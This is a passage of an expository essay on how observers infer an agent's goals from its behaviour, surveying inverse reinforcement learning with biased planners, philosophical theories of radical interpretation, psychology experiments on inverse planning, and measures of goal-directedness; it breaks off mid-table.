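An observer can make progress by assuming the planner is one of a few known types. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2015 and 2016, using Bayesian inference to estimate an agent's goals and biases at the same time. The biases included short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that.

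Suppose an agent values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + 0.2t) times as much as the same reward today. Then $100 in 30 days is worth about 14.3 and $110 in 31 days about 15.3, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow only 91.7, so the agent takes the smaller sum. An agent who discounts by a constant factor each day would never reverse her preference like this. The reversal is therefore evidence of hyperbolic discounting, provided the observer assumes that the agent values money the same way on both dates.

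Agents with this bias may also differ in whether they foresee it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated both kinds. A naive agent heading for a large reward passes close to a smaller one, gives in to temptation and stays there. A sophisticated agent takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. An observer who considers both kinds of planner can conclude that both agents wanted the large reward, although only one reached it.

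The method can infer a badly wrong goal if its list of possible biases omits the one the agent has. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated how long it would take. But an observer who considers only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and a machine that acted on this might delete the paper so that she can write it again.

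Modelling the agent's bias correctly can be surprisingly useful, however. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give an example in *Human irrationality* in which a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about her bias learns more from her than from the rational person.

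### Learning the planner from known goals

An observer can try to learn the planner from data instead of listing biases. Shah and colleagues first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough to identify the agent's goal, because an agent that consistently maximises R behaves exactly like one that consistently minimises −R. They therefore tested two further assumptions. One was that the observer knows the agent's goals in some tasks. The other was that the agent is close to optimal. They built in this second assumption by first training the model of the planner on simulated optimal agents, then adjusting the model and the inferred rewards together.

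The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards, and they sometimes slipped sideways. The six types of agent were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, and each type also had a noisy version. The researchers used 8,000 policies per experiment. When some goals were known, they trained a neural network to imitate the planner on 7,000 policies and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. They then calculated how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would get by pursuing the inferred goal.

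The average score over all 12 agents was 89.5% with known goals and 86.4% with the assumption of near-optimality. Networks that didn't learn from the actual agents scored 79.7% when trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational agent and 67.0% when trained to imitate an optimal one. This suggests that learning the planner is better than assuming the wrong one. But the networks also planned imperfectly. The next table compares the planner learned from known goals with an exact planner that assumed near-perfect choices.

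| Agent | Exact, no noise | Learned, no noise | Exact, with noise | Learned, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 86.9% | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| Naive | 96.1% | 91.1% | 47.7% | 98.5% |
| Sophisticated | 96.7% | 91.8% | 48.0% | 98.8% |
| Short-sighted | 87.5% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 95.6% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 82.1% | 8.7% | 79.2% |
| Underconfident | 98.9% | 86.7% | 92.1% | 91.2% |

The exact planner did better for every type of agent when there was no noise, even though its assumption was false for five of the six, but it often failed completely when noise was added. The scores are also a lenient test of whether the inferred goal is right, because finding the best square and staying there is usually enough in these grids. An observer could get a high score while being wrong about all the other squares.

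When Shah and colleagues removed the initial training on optimal agents, the average score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted the agents' actions better. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly in grids with new walls, compared with 63.6% for the version with the initial training. The planner and the reward function together predicted actions well, but the reward function was almost useless for identifying the agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect this when only the fit to behaviour guides the search.

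Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it learns to predict the rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. In the same kind of grids, their method did at least as well as Shah and colleagues' learned planner for every type of agent, and came close to the maximum.

They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, usually with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. A score of 1 means the robot reached the goal, and 0 means it ended up no closer than it started. In one experiment, the robot had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching towards the target. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, against 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards,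 while methods that imitate the demonstrations scored 0 or less. When the demonstrations instead circled a wrong position, the score on this task was 0.78, but it fell to 0.02 with only 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states for each.

Some demonstrations reached for a point on the opposite side from the goal. An observer who didn't know the rewards would mistake that point for the goal. A network trained on examples with known rewards can learn that this kind of agent always reaches the wrong way. Known goals can therefore resolve ambiguities that behaviour alone cannot, including whether to reverse the signs of the inferred rewards.

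Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under certain technical conditions, their method does as well as the observed behaviour allows. If two agents with different goals behave identically, the method can only average over those goals. The proof also requires that the new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. In their experiments a simulator supplied the rewards, but for people, someone has to say what the goals were in the training tasks. A researcher who pays participants to reach a square on a screen can reasonably assume that they want to reach it, but this is still an assumption about their goals. The participants may also plan differently when they look for a job or a partner.

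### When the planner is slightly wrong

Nobody has an exact model of human planning, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred goal. In the two rooms, assuming a Boltzmann-rational planner with β = 1 gave a reward difference of 2.44 between coffee and tea. If β is 0.9, the true difference is 2.71, so a 10% error in β leads to a similar error in the reward difference.

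Larger errors can reverse the conclusion. Suppose she prefers coffee but goes to the tea room out of habit 60% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that she prefers tea, and more data will only make him more certain. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2022 that an incorrect planner almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can reliably identify the best policies only if the agent takes the best actions most often.

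Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that, in theory, even a tiny error in the assumed planner can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They measured this error by the KL divergence between the assumed and true planners, which is zero if both give every action the same probability. Their result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. For any assumed planner, any set of observations and any margin of error, however small, there is a true planner within that margin for which the inferred reward's squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward functions.

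Hong and colleagues construct this planner by changing the assumed one only at the exact actions that the observer happened to record. If he saw a driver press the pedal to 31.7%, the true planner has a narrow spike at 31.7% and is otherwise almost unchanged. The spike contains so little probability that the two planners are nearly the same, but every action in the observer's data falls on a spike. Hong and colleagues regard this as an artificial case, and it is hard to see why a real person's biases would coincide with the actions an observer recorded.

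They also proved a more encouraging result. If both planners are what they call strongly log-concave, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the positive number c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence then halves the bound on the error. Roughly, the condition means that once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. This seems natural for a choice between two drinks, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

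Their experiments agreed with the encouraging result. Simulated agents in a grid could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or take a riskier route to a goal of unknown value. Some agents underestimated the 30% chance of going in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred value shrank as the assumed planner got closer to the agent's own. The researchers also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimate of where they were trying to land improved as Hong and colleagues moved the assumed planner from near-optimal play towards a model of these players.

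These are reasons to think that better models of human planning will usually give better estimates of human goals. But in each experiment the observer knew the form of the goal and had to find only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. The researchers also improved the planning model by combining it with a model of how people played when the goal was known, a model that an ordinary observer doesn't have. And the theorem's guarantee covers only an observer whose planning model is nearly right, so it doesn't rule out confusing a planner that always does what is best for the agent with one that always does what is worst.

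### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that we can never know what people want. We judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and we often agree. Since their result applies to human observers too, they infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. Our agreement shows that we share these assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. Philosophers have long discussed one of them as the principle of charity, which is that we should interpret others as mostly reasonable.

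Fairly weak normative assumptions can be enough to infer a goal in a simple case. Suppose the observer assumes that the woman cares only about which room she is in, and that she does better by her own standards than she would by choosing rooms at random. The first assumption excludes the accounts on which she is rewarded or punished for her actions. The second excludes the accounts on which nothing matters to her or she hates coffee. The observer can then conclude that she prefers coffee to tea without assuming that she is a perfect optimiser.

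With a third room, the observer can conclude less from the same assumptions. If tea is worth 0 to her, coffee 0.8 and juice 1, then choosing at random gives her an average of 0.6 an hour. She does better than random by staying with the coffee, although she would be happier with juice. To conclude that she likes coffee best, the observer needs a stronger assumption about how good she is at getting what she wants.

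Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions could also help. For example, suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. She loses only if Bob has a pair of tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want to win, and expect to because Bob is unlikely to have a pair of tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so sure of himself. The two goals are exact opposites here, but either one explains why she calls.

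If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The code would show which goal she has, even if her actions didn't. But we would have to know that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and the states of a human brain have no labels.

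## Principles of interpretation as a way to choose among goals

When a colleague walks to the coffee room every morning, people usually assume she wants coffee. Her behaviour would also make sense if she hated coffee and always did what was worst for her, but people reject that explanation without noticing. The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each tried to state the principles behind such judgements. All three assume that the agent is roughly rational, but they differ in what else they assume about its goals.

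### Davidson's radical interpreter

Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets someone whose language he doesn't know. Suppose she points at a steaming pot and says "gavo". The word probably means coffee if she believes the pot contains coffee, and tea if she believes it contains tea. The interpreter needs to know her beliefs to work out what she means, but he would normally learn her beliefs from what she says.

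Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. W. V. Quine had used it as a rule for translators, under which a translation is probably wrong if it makes someone say something startlingly false. Davidson considered it a condition of interpreting anyone at all. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is largely rational and right about most things. He can see that the pot contains coffee, so he assumes that she can see it too. If she later says "gavo" about a pot of tea, he can change his translation or decide that she has made a mistake, depending on which makes better sense of everything else she says and does.

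Davidson later added desires to the method, using as evidence which of two sentences the person would prefer to be true. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, quotes him as looking for a theory on which the person is "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's standards. Taken literally, this is a strong assumption about the person's goals, because it means she mostly wants what the interpreter thinks is worth wanting.

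### Lewis's six principles

Lewis wants to know how far the physical facts about a man called Karl settle what he believes, wants and means, given what we all take for granted about people. He imagines an interpreter who knows all these facts, including how Karl's body would move in other circumstances, but starts with no knowledge of his mind. Nobody could be in this position, and Lewis isn't proposing a practical method. He lists six principles that an account of Karl should roughly satisfy.

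| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what, in our opinion, he ought to, allowing for his history |
| Rationalisation | What he does has the highest expected utility, given his beliefs and desires |
| Truthfulness | He has the beliefs and desires of someone who shares a practice of speaking truthfully |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
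| Manifestation | He is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason to hide it |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using the principles of charity and rationalisation and treating his speech as just more behaviour. Only then would he interpret Karl's words. He thought Davidson relied too much on language as evidence of belief.

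A crude version of charity would give Karl our own beliefs and desires. Lewis's improved version requires that a single way of learning from evidence would lead roughly to our beliefs given our history, and roughly to Karl's given his. It also requires that a single set of basic values would produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. For example, suppose a doctor has wrongly told Karl that coffee is poisoning him, and he pours it away. We can say that he values his health as we do and has a false belief that we would have formed in his place.

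Lewis thus assumes that Karl's most basic values are roughly ours, but not that he wants the same things as us in every situation. Lewis says "roughly" because upbringing affects values as well as beliefs, so Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel, for example.

### Why rationality is not enough

Lewis argues in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that without charity, many absurd accounts of a person would fit the evidence perfectly. Suppose a woman cares about the people who grow her coffee, although she will never meet them. Tea is worth 0.8 to her. Coffee is worth 1 if the growers are doing well and 0 if they are miserable. Her credence that they are doing well is 0.6, so she takes tea. Then she reads a favourable report, her credence rises to 0.9, and she switches to coffee.

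On a perverse account of the same behaviour, coffee is worth 1 to her if the growers are miserable and 0 if they are doing well. Her credence that they were miserable was 0.6, and the favourable report has raised it to 0.9. She still maximises expected utility, and she can revise her credences this way without breaking any law of probability. Lewis's general method is to take two ways the world might be that are alike in everything the person observes and does, and swap their credences and utilities, which never changes which action is best. The perverse account is harder to exclude than Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner because it leaves the planner exactly as the observer assumed.

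The interpreter can exclude this account without assuming anything about her goals, by assuming that she treats a favourable report as good news. But this doesn't help when she has no evidence either way. Suppose she visits her grandmother's grave and has a credence of ½ that the dead notice such visits. On one account, a visit is worth 1 to her if her grandmother notices and 0 if not. On another, the values are reversed. The visit has an expected utility of ½ on both accounts. Anything she says about it is more behaviour to explain. To choose between the accounts, the interpreter needs a presumption about what granddaughters want.

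Lewis says that principles of charity impose "a priori – albeit defeasible – presumptions" about what people are apt to believe and desire. So he agrees that an interpreter has to assume something about the goal before looking at the behaviour, though the behaviour may later give the interpreter reason to revise that assumption.

One of these presumptions concerns what kind of thing a goal can be. Lewis compares a desire for a long life with a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants to live for an even number of weeks. Someone born on a Tuesday would act the same way with either desire. Lewis thinks we should ascribe the simple desire because it concerns a more natural property, roughly one shared by things that really resemble each other. He regards naturalness as a fact about the world rather than a matter of the interpreter's taste. This presumption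 is much weaker than the presumption that people love the good. But we can't use it to work out what the granddaughter wants, because being noticed and going unnoticed seem equally natural.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the indeterminacy thesis is that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes. Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. When no account of a person satisfies all the principles perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to believe that two accounts could both satisfy the principles perfectly while attributing different beliefs or desires. This is more a statement of faith than an argument, and Lewis calls it his "credo". If someone proved that the known principles allowed two such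 accounts, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the principles.

### Elliott on whether choices could settle the matter

Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that Savage's representation theorem does not contradict Lewis, even though it derives a single set of credences and utilities from an agent's preferences. The theorem starts from a complete ranking of options, which Lewis's interpreter has no way to get.

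Other philosophers had suggested that Lewis distrusted such theorems because they assume an implausibly rich set of options. Elliott thinks the problem would remain however many options there were, because the theorems rely on what an agent would do if her options were different. Lewis's interpreter knows only how she would respond to different evidence.

Suppose an agent ranks coffee above tea, tea above cocoa, and cocoa above water. When all four are available, she takes coffee, which doesn't show how she ranks the others. To find out how she ranks tea and cocoa, the interpreter would need to know what she would do if she learned only that she was going to have one of these two. But her evidence consists of sights and sounds, and she always learns other things from them. A notice that there is no coffee or water today also suggests a problem with the supply, which may change what she thinks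 of the tea.

Economists instead imagine that only tea and cocoa are available, and take her choice between them to reveal her actual preference. Elliott argues that this doesn't work in general, because in any real situation she has a huge number of options, including absurd ones. Suppose she has a hundred, and all but the 83rd and 84th best were removed. She would behave differently only if she believed the others were gone, and to believe that she would have to change many of her other beliefs. Her preferences in that situation may differ from the ones she has now.

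Elliott accepts that removing a few options may do no harm, so an experimenter who hides the coffee can still learn how a person ranks tea and cocoa. But we can't extend this method to all her preferences. Elliott therefore thinks the underdetermination is worse than Lewis claimed, because a person's choices don't even determine all her preferences among her own possible actions.

Lewis also assumes that basic values never change. Elliott points out that the interpreter might be helped if they changed in a regular way. For example, someone who is confident that she is in a loving relationship with Karl might care more and more about his welfare over time. An account that includes this belief would then predict different later behaviour from one that doesn't. But Elliott doubts that people's values change systematically enough to solve the problem.

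An interpreter can also look beyond the individual. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983), Lewis says he had stated his problem in "an unduly individualistic way". On his later view, as Elliott describes it, a physical state is a desire for coffee if it typically plays the role of that desire in creatures like Karl, even if it plays a different role in Karl himself. So if Karl is in this state but goes to the tea room out of habit, he still wants coffee. This gives the interpreter more evidence than one person's behaviour, but the interpreter must first interpret the typical cases.

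### Dennett and language agents

On Dennett's simpler test, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them, an approach he calls the intentional stance. The interpreter works out what the system ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. For an animal, the interpreter might start by assuming that it wants food and safety. This assumes something about the animal's goals, but only as a first guess, which the interpreter can drop if it predicts badly.

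Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, mention the worry that on views of this kind even a thermometer might count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett replies that we should ascribe beliefs and desires to a system only if this explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Researchers have since based numerical measures on his idea.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply Davidson's and Dennett's views to language agents, programs that use a language model to make plans based on stored observations and goals. One such agent, in a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023, visited every resident to invite them to a Valentine's Day party and ask what they would like to do there. Without the goal of holding a party, these conversations would have little in common. On both views, then, the agent wanted to hold one. We can check this interpretation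 unusually directly, because the agent's initial description included the goal.

### A circle or a set of hypotheses

All these interpreters use beliefs to work out desires and desires to work out beliefs. This reasoning is circular, but not viciously so if a wrong interpretation eventually leads to a conflict. In a crossword, for example, each answer supports the ones that cross it, but a wrong answer usually leads to a square where no letter fits.

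Lewis thinks his principles partly define belief and desire, so nothing counts as a person's desires unless it more or less fits them. But he also claims that almost every human being has some set of beliefs and desires that fits the principles. This claim is empirical and could have been false.

This claim would be empty without some limits on what Karl may believe and want, because a utility function that gives 1 to whatever he does would always satisfy the rationalisation principle. Charity excludes that function, so an interpretation can fail. Assuming something about goals in advance can therefore make a theory easier to refute.

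The reasoning becomes viciously circular when two interpretations fit the behaviour equally well and only the presumption favours one of them. If we think a man likes company and he starts avoiding his friends, we can change our minds. But nothing the granddaughter does could show that she would prefer to go unnoticed. We assumed that she wants her grandmother to notice, then inferred this from her behaviour.

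This charge hardly applies to Dennett's interpreter, who keeps a goal only as long as it helps him predict behaviour. Lewis's interpreter can revise his presumptions when another account fits better, but has to rely on them when two accounts fit equally well. Davidson's principle is the hardest to test. If someone seemed wrong about almost everything, Davidson would conclude that we had failed to interpret her, so nobody could be a counterexample.

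### Whose values the interpreter uses

Suppose Karl gets up at four every morning to pray, and two interpreters apply the crude version of charity to him. One shares his faith and will probably conclude that he values prayer. The other sees no good in prayer and may conclude that he wants to impress his neighbours. The goal they attribute to Karl will then seem to depend on their own values.

Lewis anticipates the objection that what Karl ought to want is only our opinion. He replies by asking whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. This is a good reply if the interpreter has to judge what is worth wanting. But the interpreter could instead ask what people like Karl usually want, whether or not he agrees with them. Lewis partly does this already by allowing for upbringing, because an unbeliever can recognise that he might have valued prayer too if he had grown up as Karl did. This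 allowance would help much less with a creature whose upbringing and biology were completely different from the interpreter's.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that interpretation has to be charitable. McGinn argues that if Davidson were right, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would not arise, which is absurd. This argument is about beliefs, but there is a similar problem for desires. We can understand a poisoner well enough to convict him without finding anything good in what he wanted. Davidson could answer that we understand the poisoner only because most of his other desires, such as wanting his victim's money, are ordinary.

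Both sides are partly right. The poisoner example shows that an interpreter needs a view about which goals are likely, rather than which are good. But the interpreter can learn which goals are likely only by interpreting other people first, which raises the same question about them. So the interpreter must presume something about what people want before getting any evidence from their behaviour.

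### How people infer goals from movement

Psychologists have studied which presumptions people use. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people infer goals by running a model of planning in reverse. This amounts to Bayesian IRL with a planner that takes short routes but occasionally makes mistakes.

Earlier evidence suggested that infants make a similar assumption about efficiency. In experiments that Baker and colleagues review, infants aged six to twelve months expected even simple moving shapes to take efficient routes, and could infer any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two. By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2017), children ascribe beliefs and desires by assuming that people plan to maximise their utility.

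Baker and colleagues showed adults animations of a small circle moving across a grid, and described the circle as an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, the grid contained three possible goals, labelled A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien reached a goal, and 16 participants rated how likely each goal was.

The participants took account of what the alien could have done instead. When the wall was solid, the alien had to go around it to reach either A or B, so they could at first infer little from its path about which it wanted. When the wall had a gap that gave a shorter way to B and the alien still went around, they thought B was less likely to be its goal.

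In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer part of each path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach a marked goal from up to four starting points, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table shows how closely four models matched the average ratings, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

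| What the model allows the alien to want | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, possibly with one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever it has just moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The models differ only in their assumptions about goals, and no single assumption was best in every experiment. People seem to have allowed for the alien changing its mind when they judged its current or past goals, and for it stopping on the way when they predicted its future route. The two models in which goals can change had to be extended for the third experiment, and they still predicted erratic behaviour.

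In the first experiment, a simple rule based on the alien's last move did almost as well as the best model. It failed mainly when the last few steps were compatible with both goals A and B but the earlier route around or through the wall favoured one of them. The evidence that people use the whole path therefore comes from a few of the animations.

Baker and colleagues point out that an infinite number of goals could explain any behaviour, because an observer can always suppose another stop along the way. A Bayesian observer can still choose among these goals by giving each particular stop a low prior probability. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that a neighbour will make one stop on her way home, and that it is equally likely to be at any of 100 places. No stop is then 100 times as probable as a stop at the post office. If she is 20 times as likely to detour past the post office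 when she has business there as when she is just wandering, then after one such detour, no stop is still five times as probable. After a second detour on another day, the stop at the post office is four times as probable as no stop, assuming that she has the same plan on both days and that any wandering on one day is independent of the other.

The high correlations show that people reason much like the models in this setting, but not that people are good at discovering goals. The experimenters drew the paths and did much of the interpretation in advance. They told participants that the circles were agents, and in the first two experiments they supplied the complete list of goals. In the third, they marked the final goal, though the model allowed for a stop at any square. The models also assumed how much effort each step took the alien.

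*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses how people come up with possible goals. In its task, the observer infers which word someone is spelling, which can be any word the available letters allow. The proposed model first guesses words that the letters so far suggest, then uses inverse planning to reject words that would make the person's actions irrational. The researchers compare it with a model that only guesses and with an exact Bayesian observer that considers every possible English word. They designed some rounds so that the early moves would suggest the wrong word.

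This is a much longer list than A, B and C, but the observer still knows that the goal is to spell an English word. If we saw someone arranging letters on a table at home, we would also have to consider that she might be tidying them away.

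## Testing a proposed goal against behaviour

An observer who has to assume something about an agent's goal can state the assumption openly. He proposes a goal, works out how an agent with that goal would behave, and checks how well this predicts what the agent does. The proposal can come from anywhere, as long as the agent's behaviour could count as evidence against it.

### Purpose as a final condition

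In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose without looking inside the agent. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering considers the essay central to the founding of cybernetics, a field of work on complex systems.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the agent reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose but a clock doesn't, because the clock's orderly movement isn't directed towards any particular final condition.

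Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that this definition makes any behaviour purposeful, since an observer can always find some final condition that the behaviour led to. He also noted that the essay never defines "correlation", and that even a motionless object "behaves" by its definition if the things around it move. Suppose a clock stops just as a cat leaves the room. The clock has reached a definite correlation in time with another event. If we reply that this isn't what the clock is for, we are relying on its makers' purposes.

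Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). Taylor thought they had removed some difficulties but not the fundamental ones. His own account of purpose included beliefs and desires, which they had tried to do without.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) offers a partial answer. It argues that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the agent's movements. An observer can test for this by moving the supposed goal and checking whether the behaviour changes. A target-seeking torpedo turns when its target turns. But suppose a clock stops at ten past four, just as a cat leaves the room. The clock would have stopped at the same time even if someone had kept the cat in the room until five, so there is no sign that the cat's leaving guided it.

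But this test needs a target that exists. The philosopher Israel Scheffler later raised the problem of the missing goal-object. A cat may wait for a mouse beside an empty hole, where there is no mouse to send signals or correlate with the cat's behaviour.

### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a numerical score for comparing a proposed goal with actual behaviour, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, sees cheese on the left or the right with equal probability, and moves left or right. The observer calculates the mouse's score in four steps.

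1. He draws a causal model with three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. The first influences the second, and both influence the third.
2. He proposes a utility function, here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. He works out what to expect from a mouse with this goal. It may be good or bad at reaching cheese, so for each expected utility it could achieve, he takes the most random policy that achieves it. These are the policies of a Boltzmann-rational agent with different values of its reliability, β.
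4. He finds the policy among these that best predicts the mouse, and measures how much better it predicts than a coin toss.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, and the observer's prediction gives this a probability of q. MacDermott and colleagues measure accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does. A coin toss always gives ½, so the score is

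p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q) − ln ½, for the best available q.

The best q is p. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, the highest possible score here. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the best prediction has β = ln 2. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, so this mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

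We can read the score as evidence for the goal over pure chance. If the second mouse reaches the cheese in eight trials out of ten, its record is about seven times as probable under the best prediction as under coin tosses. For a mouse that succeeds ten times out of ten, the factor is 1,024. These factors slightly overstate the evidence for the goal, because the observer chose β after seeing the results.

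He has to choose β this way because utilities have no natural scale. If he fixed β at 1, he would give the perfect mouse's moves a probability of 0.88. Doubling the utilities to 2 and −2 would raise this to 0.98, and the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though nothing about it had changed.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The score measures how unlikely the mouse's choices are to be accidental, so it can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner.

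### Widening the list of candidate goals

An observer with no particular utility function in mind can calculate the score for every function in some class and take the highest score. For example, if utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it, or doesn't care.

The table shows the scores of four mice for three classes of utility function.

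| The mouse | Utility depends on getting the cheese | Utility depends on where it ends up | Utility depends on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes left or right at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a mouse that can only turn left scores as high as one that always finds the cheese. For every policy, the class now contains a function that fits it, so the score reflects only how predictable the mouse is.

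MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. They suggest that measuring how far a language model pursues the text it produces would not be very insightful. They propose choosing variables that exclude the agent's actions, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Excluding actions doesn't help with the mouse, because where it ends up shows which way it went. The observer still has to assume that a fondness for the left side isn't a serious candidate for its goal.

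Experiments by MacDermott and colleagues show a subtler effect of widening the class. A simulated agent had to cross a 4-by-10 grid to reach a goal while wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. The researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and calculated the score of an agent that always acted optimally.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward function | Best score a neural network found |
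|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward function mostly fell as the goal grew, because success is less impressive when many policies succeed. The neural network could represent many reward functions, and its score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. A reward function that values only those squares predicts this behaviour better than the true one, so the highest-scoring goal here is narrower than the real one. In the first row, the network scored below the true function because its search finds only a lower bound.

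Another experiment suggests that the score depends heavily on the assumed planner. Agents that departed from the optimal policy one time in ten scored only 2.4 when tested against their true reward function, but 26.1 when the network could choose the function. Although the proposed goal was correct, the first score was probably low because the test assumed Boltzmann-rational agents, which rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward. These agents erred as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

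### Goal-seekers and devices

Predicting a system's behaviour better than chance is weak evidence that it has a goal, because a simple mechanism can also behave predictably. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) therefore compare the hypothesis that a system seeks a goal with the hypothesis that it just reacts to its inputs. They give each hypothesis a prior probability of ½ and update by Bayes' rule.

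In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If it is modelled as a goal-seeker, its goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it takes the best step except for occasional errors. The model treats every error rate as equally likely beforehand. If the triangle is modelled as a device, it follows a table that gives an action for each combination of its last move and the kind of square it faces. With 24 combinations and four actions, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. A device can also make errors.

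The next table shows how badly each hypothesis predicted six paths. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the hypothesis gave the path, so lower is better. A difference of 1 means that one hypothesis made the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other did.

| Path | Device | Goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
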